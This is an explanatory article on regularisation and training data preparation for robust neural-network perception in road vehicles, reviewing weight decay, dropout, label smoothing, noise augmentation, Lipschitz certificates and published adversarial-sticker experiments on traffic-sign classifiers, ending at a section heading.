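# Regularisation and Training Data Preparation for Robust Neural Network Perception in Road Vehicles

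## What regularisation and data preparation are meant to fix

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use neural networks to find other road users, read signs and tell the road from the pavement. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples instead of writing rules. The trained network can do very well on images like those examples but fail on one that differs in a way a human driver would hardly notice. Regularisation and training data preparation are two standard ways to reduce such failures. Regularisation is any constraint added to training that favours simpler or less sensitive networks over those that merely fit the examples. Training data preparation means choosing, labelling, altering, generating or removing examples.

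*A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), written at the car industry supplier Continental, collects methods that could support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Schwalbe and Schels judged the methods in ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, insufficient for systems that learn from data. To make a network robust, they recommended regularisation and training data preparation. Engineers can prepare the data by adding adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs built to make the network fail, or by removing non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can destroy.

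A test team can try only a finite number of images. When a network finds the pedestrian in one of them, the result is useful to the extent that it carries over to neighbouring images, such as the same street a moment later or the same pedestrian under a slightly brighter sky. If neighbouring images can produce a different output, a passed test shows little beyond the image tested, and no practical number of tests can support a claim about how the network will perform on the road.

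Robustness here means how little a network's performance falls under a stated kind of input change. The kind of change has to be stated because a network that performs well on blurred images may still fail in fog.

### How a perception network learns

A car's camera might capture a frame of a wet street at dusk, with a cyclist ahead, a parked van on the right and a speed limit sign. Classification assigns an input to one of a set of categories, so a classifier that receives the patch around the sign should output "speed limit 30". Detection also locates objects, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a category such as cyclist or van. Segmentation gives every pixel a category, which produces a map of the road, pavement, cyclist, van and so on. In the design that *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats as typical,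 the object list or segmentation map goes to a planning module, which works out how the car should move. Detectors and segmentation networks both contain a classifier that works on regions or pixels, so experiments on plain image classifiers have some bearing on cars, though how much is often unclear.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A classifier outputs a probability for each category, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. For a picture of a cyclist, a probability of 0.9 for "cyclist" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program calculates how the average loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

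Engineers minimise the loss on training examples so that the network will do well on new ones. A network that is flexible enough can overfit, which means that it fits accidental details of the training photographs, even the noise in their pixels, and then does badly on new photographs. To detect this, engineers split their labelled data into three sets. They use the training data to set the weights, and the validation data to judge the network during training and choose its settings. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, explains that the validation data have no effect on the weight updates. Engineers keep the test data for one final evaluation. The usual sign of overfitting is a training loss that keeps falling after the validation loss has stopped falling.

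The training, validation and test sets often come from the same recording campaign. A good test score then shows that the network performs well on new images of the same sort. If nobody recorded in fog, the score does not measure how well the network performs in fog.

### Corruptions, attacks and shifts

A corruption is a non-malicious degradation of the input. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a data set of deliberately degraded driving footage, covers the kinds that affect car cameras: low light, glare, motion blur, sensor noise, bad weather, compression artefacts and partly covered views. *RESBev* (2026) adds hardware faults, such as a crashed camera or lost frames.

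An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the network get it wrong. The alteration can be a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, or a physical object. One threat that Pavlitska and colleagues analyse is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network output empty road where the vehicle stands.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Corruptions can cause it, but it can also occur when images are sharp. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from carmakers, suppliers and institutes, gives the examples of changed camera set-ups and a street full of people for a carnival or a cycling race. Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in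 which the system is meant to work. The world inside that domain still changes after the training data are complete.

The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Houben and colleagues regard adversarial robustness as perhaps more a security matter than a safety one, but consider corruption robustness highly relevant to safety because corruptions such as fog occur without an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise distinguish poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes from poor robustness to altered inputs. Their proposed treatments are still close to the advice of 2020. They suggest data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples that keep their original labels) for objects absent from the training data, and robust or adversarial training for objects and stickers crafted to mislead the network. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples generated against the network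 as it learns.

### The regularised objective

In its explicit form, regularisation changes what the training program minimises. For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$, the program looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda R(\theta).$$

Training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda R$, where $R$ is a penalty that grows with whatever the engineers want less of and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the loss. At $\lambda=0$, training only fits the network to the data. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network becomes too constrained to fit the data.

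Weight decay uses the sum of the squared weights as $R$, so each training step also shrinks the weights slightly. The other common techniques leave the formula alone and constrain the network in other ways:

- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, so that no unit can depend on a particular partner being there.
- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct category with something lower and spreads the remainder evenly. With ten categories and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct one gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.
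- Early stopping ends training once the validation loss has failed to improve for a set number of passes, and keeps the best weights found so far.

In *Deep Learning Regularization*, Ghodsi derives a close link between early stopping and weight decay. If the weights start at zero and the loss is roughly quadratic, stopping after $\tau$ small steps of size $\eta$ has about the same effect as weight decay with a coefficient of $1/(\tau\eta)$, so fewer steps correspond to a stronger penalty.

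All four techniques are primarily meant to prevent overfitting, so that a network performs well on new images similar to those it was trained on. Whether they also help with degraded images has to be tested, and the results for label smoothing conflict. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. Label smoothing raised accuracy on clean images but lowered robustness on every corruption measure in the study. Stronger weight decay improved neither accuracy on clean images nor robustness to corruption. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) used the same network and photo collection and reported that label smoothing made the network more robust, but its assessment included adversarially attacked and partly covered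 images as well as corrupted ones.

In *RobustART* (2021), a comparison of many kinds of network, label smoothing helped mainly against adversarial noise and did comparatively little against natural corruptions. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, found that too much label smoothing harms corruption robustness. These results suggest that label smoothing is unlikely to help much when a camera is in fog.

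The effect of dropout depends on the type of network. *RobustART* measured it on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with computer-generated noise, blur, weather and other corruptions. Dropout raised the score of one vision transformer, a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 29.9 to 40.5. In convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image, its effect on robustness to corruptions was ambiguous. In most cases, dropout also made networks of both designs slightly weaker against attacks. Advice to regularise is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the technique, the network and the kind of input change.

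Early stopping normally relies on clean validation images, so the validation loss does not directly measure robustness to corrupted ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that the layers nearest the input responded most stably to corrupted images early in training and less stably as training continued. When they froze those layers early and trained the rest of a ResNet-50 to the end, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%, though the network still misclassified more than half of the corrupted images.

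### When altered data amount to a penalty

Regularisation and data preparation, which Schwalbe and Schels list as separate measures, are the same measure in at least one case. The simplest data augmentation adds a little random noise to every pixel and keeps the label. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that this has the effect of penalising the network's sensitivity to its input.

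The derivation is short. Let the network have one output $f(x)$ and let the loss be the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. Add noise $\varepsilon$ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ records how fast the output changes with each input value, and the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe curvature. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Every term with a single noise component averages to zero, and so does every product of two different components, while each squared component averages to $\sigma^2$. Up to that order,

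$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\Delta f(x),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each input direction. The first term is the ordinary loss. The middle one is a penalty on the squared gradient, with the noise variance in the role of $\lambda$. The last term is awkward, because it can be negative, and then training could lower the loss by making the network more sharply curved.

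Bishop showed that this last term vanishes, to order $\sigma^2$, when the network's output equals the average label for each input. The network that minimises the noisy loss departs from that average only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The term already has a factor of $\sigma^2$, so what remains is of order $\sigma^4$. Individual errors can stay large as long as they average out at each input. The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average.

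If every training image occurs once, with one label, the condition is that the network fits its training labels, and Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) state it in that form in *Staying on the Manifold*. A network halfway through training does not meet the condition in either form. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that if the network's outputs are too high or too low on average, the leftover term may encourage strong curvature and lead training to a poor solution. For the logarithmic loss that classifiers normally use, Bishop derives the same penalty with the squared gradient divided by $p(1-p)$ for an output probability $p$, so a given sensitivity is penalised most where the network is nearly certain.

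For a linear function, no approximation is needed. If $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both inputs, the output shifts by $3\varepsilon_1+4\varepsilon_2$, which has a variance of $9\times0.01+16\times0.01=0.25$. The noise therefore adds exactly 0.25 to the squared error on average, whatever the label. (Bishop's error function includes a factor of one half, which would make it 0.125.) The 0.25 equals the noise variance, 0.01, times the sum of the squared weights, 25, so the noise acts as weight decay with $\lambda=0.01$, as Liang also derives in *Deep Learning Basics Lecture 4*. Halving both weights would cut the penalty to 0.0625, but this lowers the total error only if the worse fit adds less error than the smaller penalty removes.

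Rifai and colleagues compared training with input noise and training with an explicit gradient penalty on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. On MNIST, a plain network misread 1.82% of the test digits. Noise reduced this to 1.33%, and the penalty reduced it to 1.31%. On USPS, the plain network's error was 5.74%, and each method reduced it to 4.85%. Combining the two methods reduced the error slightly further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

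The argument about testing also depends on the gradient. In the linear example, the gradient has length 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5. A smaller gradient means that neighbouring images get similar outputs, so a passed test covers more of the images around the one tested. For a real network this holds only near the image where the gradient is measured, and the penalty is applied at the training images rather than at those a car will meet. Rifai and colleagues point out that the penalty guarantees flatness only for an infinitesimal step away from a training example.

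Fog changes nearly all the pixels in an image together and by a lot, while independent pixel noise produces images that no camera would record in any weather. Jacobsen and colleagues describe realistic inputs as a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, with random noise pointing almost straight out of it. Engineers who want robustness to fog therefore have a reason to train on foggy-looking images, but these changes are too large for the equivalence between data augmentation and regularisation to hold. Engineers also have to make sure the label is still correct after the change. Liang gives the example of the letter "b", which becomes a "d" when mirrored. Similarly, mirroring a "keep left" sign produces a "keep right" sign.

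### Benchmark, sensor data, traffic

Evidence for either measure comes at three levels, and a gain at one need not appear at the next.

The lowest level is a benchmark score, a network's result on a fixed test set, often with corruptions added by computer. For classifiers, the score is usually accuracy, the share of correct answers. For detectors, it is mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. For segmentation, it is mean intersection over union. This takes the number of pixels that both the network and the label assign to a category, divides it by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and averages the results over all categories. Benchmarks are popular because they let researchers control the test conditions. *DRIVE-C* notes that ordinary driving data sets such as KITTI and nuScenes contain natural conditions but give researchers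 no systematic way to set the type or severity of a degradation.

The next level up is error on real sensor data, such as camera images taken in fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well performance under artificial corruptions predicts performance on real images. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes street scenes and compared their scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real images of night, fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759. It was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and only 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. These correlations measure whether networks that do better than others on one test also do better on the other, so a network can rank first on both and still make far too many errors for use in a car.

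Houben and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers had evaluated most loss-modifying methods on small classification datasets, and very few rigorously on detection or segmentation. They also found it unclear whether the standard corruptions were relevant to driving. They warned that without more realistic evaluation, developers risk becoming overconfident in their networks.

The third level is failure in traffic, such as a collision, a near miss or a car not stopping when legally required to. These failures do not always coincide with perception errors. A detector can miss a cyclist in one frame and find them in the next without consequence, and a car can hit a correctly identified object because its planning module wrongly predicted how the object would move. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 rates an event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether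 the driver could still take control. A segmentation score measures none of these. Evidence about them has to come from crash reports, recalls and investigations of vehicles in service, and a serious failure may occur only once in a very large number of miles.

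## Two regularisers tested on road-scene networks

Weight decay, dropout and the other common regularisers work on any neural network, but engineers can also design a regulariser for a particular driving task. Two lines of research did this. One limits how far a network's estimate of the lane centre can move, and the other makes a segmentation network learn about distance as well. Both used real road images with computer-generated noise and attacks, so the results are benchmark scores, not error rates in bad weather.

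### A tolerance for the lane centre

Cheng (2019), working at the car supplier DENSO, studied direct perception in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*. A direct perception network takes a camera image and outputs a few numbers that a driving system can use immediately, such as road curvature or the distance to the vehicle in front. It does not produce an object list or segmentation map in between. Cheng's network outputs only the horizontal position of the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image.

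A classifier is robust to a small input change if its predicted class stays the same, but a numerical output nearly always moves a little, so the engineer has to decide how much movement is acceptable. Cheng calls this tolerance $\Delta$ and counts any output within $\Delta$ of the label as correct. $\Delta$ could come from the contract between a carmaker and its supplier. It could also reflect the imprecision of the labels. When Cheng labelled the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice, the two lane centres commonly differed by 10 pixels.

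In the simpler version of the loss, an output inside the tolerance has zero error, and an output outside it has an error equal to its distance from the nearest edge. The loss is the mean of the squares of these errors, so $\Delta=0$ gives the ordinary mean squared error. With a larger $\Delta$, training stops refining predictions that are already within the tolerance and works on those outside it.

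The full version also covers changes to the input, but Cheng applies them to features, the numbers that the network's later layers produce, rather than to pixels. Cheng picks a layer near the output, lets every feature there move up or down by at most $\kappa$, and calculates how far the output could then move.

The calculation passes intervals through the layers instead of single numbers. Suppose two features have the values $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, and $\kappa=0.1$. Then $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, the sum lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. If the layer after that subtracts the difference from the sum, the interval method gives a range of 0 to 0.8. The true result is $2b$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The method overestimates the range because it treats the sum and the difference as if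 they could vary independently. It never underestimates the range, so an output range that fits inside the tolerance is safe. The overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer, which is a good reason to start near the output. The amount of computation then also doesn't depend on how many convolutional layers come earlier.

If the calculated range runs from $L$ to $U$, and $e(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to the tolerance interval, the loss for that image is

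$$\left(\frac{e(L)+e(U)}{2}\right)^2.$$

In one of Cheng's examples, the tolerance interval runs from −1 to 4 and the output range from −2 to 5.5. The range overshoots the interval by 1 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top, an average of 1.25 before squaring. The loss is zero only when the whole range fits inside the tolerance interval. Training can therefore penalise a network whose prediction is correct if a small shift in the features could make it wrong.

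Cheng proves from this that if the loss is zero on the whole training set, any image whose features lie within $\kappa$ of a training image's features gets an output within $\Delta$ of that training image's label. In practice, the loss never gets close to zero, as Cheng acknowledges. The guarantee also concerns distances between features, and Cheng did not measure how far fog or glare moves them. Working with features may still be sensible, since it could capture changes to the whole image, such as distortion, that are hard to describe pixel by pixel. But the guarantee does not cover parts of the operational design domain that the training data do not resemble, as Cheng also points out.

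Cheng ran the experiment on TuSimple, a public collection of labelled lane images. A script found the markings to the left and right of the car and took the midpoint as the label. It also duplicated images in which the lane centre was at least 100 pixels from the middle of the picture, because these were rare. Cheng trained 20 networks from different random starting points, kept the best six, and trained each of them for ten more passes with $\Delta=10$ and $\kappa=0.01$.

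Cheng tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever direction increases the loss. Cheng looked for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that moved an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels. For some of the six networks, the robust training increased this $\varepsilon$ for a large share of the images. For at least one other network, the training made little difference. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

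This result is encouraging but very preliminary. It covers one data set, one output and six networks, and the attack takes a single step, whereas stronger attacks take many. Cheng did not test any corruptions. Cheng compared each network with its own earlier version, so the ten extra passes of training could explain part of the gain. Cheng asks for tests on more data sets and a proper study of how to choose $\Delta$, $\kappa$ and the layer.

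### Learning depth alongside segmentation

In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) regularised a segmentation network by also training it to estimate depth, the distance of each pixel from the camera. A segmentation network has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a map of categories. They attached a second decoder to the same encoder to estimate depth. The encoder then has to produce features that work for both tasks, which should make it harder to rely on patterns that fit the segmentation labels only by coincidence. The depth loss acts as the penalty $R$ in the regularised objective, but it depends on images as well as on the weights.

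Each decoder learns from its own loss at full strength. The two sets of corrections meet at the encoder, where the training program combines them:

$$g_{\text{total}}=\lambda\, g_{\text{seg}}+(1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{depth}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{seg}}$ and $g_{\text{depth}}$ are the gradients from the two tasks. Unlike in the regularised objective, a small $\lambda$ means strong regularisation. At $\lambda=0.1$, depth has nine times the weight of segmentation.

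Training a network to estimate depth normally requires labels from a laser scanner, but any video from a moving car can be used instead. The depth decoder estimates how far away each pixel in a frame is, and a small extra network estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighbouring one. These estimates determine where each point should appear in the neighbouring frame, so the program can rebuild the current frame from the neighbour's pixels. A wrong depth puts pixels in the wrong place, and the mismatch between the rebuilt frame and the real one is the loss. The program does this with the frames before and after and keeps the better match at each pixel, since an object may be hidden in one of them. A second, weaker loss term favours smooth depth except where the image has strong edges.

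After training, engineers can remove the depth decoder and the camera-motion network. This leaves an ordinary segmentation network, so the extra computation is needed only during training.

Segmentation training used 2,975 labelled street images from Cityscapes, and depth training used 28,937 unlabelled frames from KITTI. On clean Cityscapes images, mean intersection over union rose from 63.5% to 67.4% at $\lambda=0.1$. On KITTI, where the network had no segmentation labels to learn from, it rose from 43.0% to 49.6%. The weighting had little effect on Cityscapes, where every reported $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 beat the ordinary network, but a large effect on KITTI, where the score fell to 29.8% at $\lambda=0.9$.

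Klingner and colleagues measured robustness by dividing a network's score on disturbed images by its score on clean ones, so that a network gets no credit for being better to begin with. They set noise and attacks to the same strength $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At $\varepsilon=8$, about 3% of the scale, Gaussian noise left the ordinary network with 44.7% of its clean score and the depth-trained network with 61.4%. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the figures were 9.6% and 31.9%. Multiplied by the clean scores, these last two figures give absolute scores of about 6% for the ordinary network and about 21% for the depth-trained one. The relative improvement is large, but both scores are too low for use in a car.

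The 2020 experiment introduced a new task and new video at the same time. Klingner and Fingscheidt separated the two changes in a later chapter of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* by training the depth task either on KITTI or on video from Cityscapes, the source of the segmentation images. They also replaced the hand-picked $\lambda$ with GradNorm, which adjusts the task weights during training so that both tasks progress at a similar pace. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each network kept on Cityscapes, with ranges over four GradNorm settings.

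| Disturbance and strength | No depth task | Depth from KITTI | Depth from Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 4 | 75.1 | 85.5–88.1 | 79.4–82.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 8 | 44.7 | 60.7–65.4 | 41.8–45.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 16 | 18.4 | 27.5–33.3 | 8.0–15.6 |
| Gradient sign attack, 4 | 29.6 | 44.5–51.2 | 40.8–46.9 |
| Gradient sign attack, 8 | 9.6 | 30.4–33.4 | 16.2–21.8 |
| Gradient sign attack, 16 | 2.4 | 12.4–14.6 | 2.9–7.7 |

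When the depth task uses Cityscapes video, the benefit under strong noise disappears, and at the highest strength the network does worse than one with no depth task. Klingner and Fingscheidt conclude that the robustness comes mainly from the additional data from another domain. The amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, since the Cityscapes video had 83,300 frames, almost three times as many as KITTI. The KITTI footage seems to help because it looks different from Cityscapes. So under noise, this apparent regulariser works largely as training data preparation, with the depth task allowing the network to learn from unlabelled video. Under attack, the depth task itself contributes something, because even with Cityscapes video the network kept about twice as much of its score at strength 8 as the network without the depth task.

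The tests used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and two attacks, but no fog, rain or night scenes. The attacks were adapted from ones for classifiers, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacks designed for segmentation can be substantially stronger. *CORE-MTL* (2026) reports results for networks that learn segmentation and depth together, tested on Cityscapes images with simulated corruptions. In simulated fog, GradNorm scored far below a method that separates the features carrying the meaning of the scene from the remaining variation. Adding a depth task therefore doesn't by itself determine how well a network copes with fog, because the way the two tasks share the encoder also matters.

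### Weight decay and gradient penalties on their own

Neither Cheng nor Klingner and colleagues compared their method with ordinary regularisation. A fair comparison has to change one technique at a time and keep the rest of the training fixed. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, made one, though with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of tiny everyday photographs and not road scenes. These are their accuracies for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10:

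| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with weight decay | 95.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Without weight decay | 92.5% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| With label smoothing | 95.3% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| With Jacobian penalty | 95.4% | 74.5% | 66.9% |
| With roughness penalty | 95.3% | 78.4% | 82.5% |

Weight decay raised accuracy by 2.8 points on clean images and by 2.6 points on corrupted ones. Corruptions as a whole lowered accuracy by about 20 points with or without weight decay. Under Gaussian noise, weight decay made the drop larger. It also increased the drop in a larger convolutional network, but by less.

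The results under attack are more extreme. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) includes a sweep of weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01 under two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and reuses them. In a query attack, the attacker tries inputs and watches the outputs. At a weight decay of 0.0005, clean accuracy peaked at 95%, but accuracy under the transfer attack was zero. At 0.000004, clean accuracy was 87% and accuracy under the transfer attack was 41%. Accuracy under the query attack was similar at the two settings, at 28% and 26%. Tuning weight decay for the best clean accuracy could therefore lead to the setting that is worst against transfer attacks.

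In the linear example, weight decay had exactly the same effect as training with noise, but a deep network behaves differently. Kim and Kratsios measured how steeply the network's output changes with its input, in relative terms, and got 10.4 with weight decay and 4.7 without it. One likely reason is batch normalisation, a step in these networks that rescales the features in each layer. If the weights before that step shrink, the rescaling cancels the change, so smaller weights do not necessarily make the network less sensitive.

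A Jacobian penalty penalises this sensitivity directly. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so penalising its size extends the gradient penalty to networks with many outputs. According to *DREG* (2026), earlier researchers found that the penalty improved robustness to attack, but applying it to a whole network takes a lot of computation. *DREG* proposes a layer-by-layer penalty that takes less. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports a test on non-road data in which a network trained with that penalty was about one percentage point more accurate under attack, with an uncertainty of 0.6 points.

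In Kim and Kratsios's comparison, the Jacobian penalty made no useful difference to any of the three scores. They did not tune its strength, so a stronger penalty might have done more. But the result is consistent with the warning from Rifai and colleagues that gradient penalties only make a network robust to very small input changes.

The roughness penalty in the last row is Kim and Kratsios's own method, and it looks further out. It starts from the margin $\phi$, the lead of the correct category's score over the next best. Training measures the margin at the image itself, at a distance $r$ in some random direction, and at $2r$ in the same direction. It then penalises the square of

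$$\frac{\phi(2r)-2\phi(r)+\phi(0)}{r},$$

which is zero if the margin changes in a straight line. The penalty allows a steady slope and discourages bends. It raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 13 points on CIFAR-10 at no cost in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Each training step took about 3.2 times as long.

The method probably does best on noise because the random directions used in training are themselves a form of noise. Across all corruptions, the gain was only 3.5 points. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the batch, improved accuracy on corrupted images more than any of the regularisers did. It reached 82.5% on those images and lowered clean accuracy by one point. It may be worth checking whether the network's design is causing the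 problem before adding a penalty.

### Sensitivity limits built into the network

A Lipschitz constraint puts a hard limit on a network's sensitivity, whereas a penalty only discourages it. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Engineers build the layers so that this limit holds for new images as well as training images.

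The limit gives a certificate, a size below which no input change can alter the decision. If the correct category leads by $m$, the smallest output change that closes the gap lowers its score by $m/2$ and raises its rival's by $m/2$, a change of length $m/\sqrt{2}$. An input change of length $r$ moves the output by at most $Lr$, so the decision cannot change if $r$ is below $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$. With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.35.

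Massena and colleagues extended this to segmentation and trained such networks on Cityscapes. In segmentation, a single limit applies to the attacker's total change across the whole image, and the attacker will flip the least secure pixels first. Suppose four pixels have safe distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the attacker can make a change of length 0.4. Flipping the first three requires a squared length of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, which is within the limit of 0.4² = 0.16, but flipping the fourth as well would exceed it. At least one of the four pixels must therefore stay correct. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size.

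Massena and colleagues calculated a certificate for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, which is a data-centre processor, not a car computer. Their method was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of each image. They describe the networks' pixel accuracy as competitive. Segmentation is still a new use for these networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on the method, uses medical imaging as its example.

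A certificate of this kind is stronger than Cheng's guarantee in one important way, because it applies to the image the camera has just taken and does not require a training loss of zero. But it is of little use for weather. A colour image of that size has about 3.1 million values. If fog changes each of them by a tenth of the full range, the total change has a length of about 177. A change of length 1, spread evenly, would alter each value by less than a thousandth of the range, which nobody would notice. Certificates for changes of about that length are useful against faint attacks, but the changes caused by fog are far too large for them to cover.

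### Label smoothing and dropout on traffic signs

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) compared label smoothing and dropout on road data in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained two convolutional networks and two transformers using only clean images from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 categories. They then tested the networks with artificial shadows, artificial light and printed patches, all designed to fool a different network.

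Label smoothing lowered accuracy under every attack on every network, by between 0.5 and 18.7 points, and lowered clean accuracy on three of the four. Dropout lowered every score, clean and attacked. The largest loss was on the vision transformer under shadows, where accuracy fell 20.2 points from 68.1%. Results for this type of technique are better when transformers are tested on corrupted images. When Kim and Kratsios removed stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole layers at random, their transformer's accuracy on corrupted images fell from 79.0% to 77.7%. *RobustART* had found a similar split between corruptions and attacks.

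The size of the losses on traffic signs calls for some caution. Dropout lowered results on clean signs by 1.9 to 5.2 points, which is odd because its main purpose is to improve results on clean images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say they used the best settings they found for each technique, but they were testing these techniques as competitors to their own method.

That method, LAMDA, resembles label smoothing, but it gives wrong categories partial credit according to how similar their names are to the correct one, whereas ordinary smoothing treats all wrong answers alike. Confusing two speed limits therefore counts as a smaller mistake than confusing a speed limit with "no entry". LAMDA also pulls the image features towards a written description of the correct sign. Like the depth decoder, both additions are used only in training, so they add no computation at run time. LAMDA improved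 clean accuracy on GTSRB by 0.5 to 4.0 points and accuracy under shadows by 3.3 to 12.5 points.

Smoothing can also increase with how heavily the training program has altered an image, so that more damaged images get less confident labels. Siedel and colleagues found that this helped when the alterations were all of one kind, such as erased patches or added noise, but not when they were a diverse mix.

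## Traffic signs and adversarial training

The printed-patch attack that MohajerAnsari and colleagues used in 2026 dates from 2017, when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues developed it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted to find out whether a few stickers on a real stop sign could make a network read it as a different sign. Most earlier attacks altered image files, so the attacker needed access to the car's computer, whereas the sticker attack requires access only to the sign.

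### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues trained two small convolutional classifiers. One recognised 17 common US signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. They trained the other on the German GTSRB collection, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. They then photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. They used the widest angles only at the closest distance, and photographed the sign only from straight ahead at 25 feet and beyond.

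An attack counted as successful only if the network output the speed limit chosen in advance. Without stickers, the US network recognised the stop sign from all 15 positions. With black and white stickers in an abstract pattern, it output the chosen speed limit from all 15. Stickers arranged to look like graffiti worked from 10 positions, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. A car approaching that sign would have recognised it only in the last three metres, too late to stop. Abstract stickers designed for the GTSRB network worked against it from 12 positions.

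They also filmed the signs with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame. The abstract stickers made the US network give the chosen wrong answer in 84.8% of these frames and the GTSRB network in 87.5%.

The attackers knew the networks' weights and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, two advantages they might not have against a real car. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures more randomly, the US network gave the chosen wrong answer 70% of the time and the GTSRB network 60%. However, the networks still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

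A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) accepted that the attack worked on classifiers but disputed that it carried over to detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack had since fooled YOLO, a widely used detector.

### Training on the worst case

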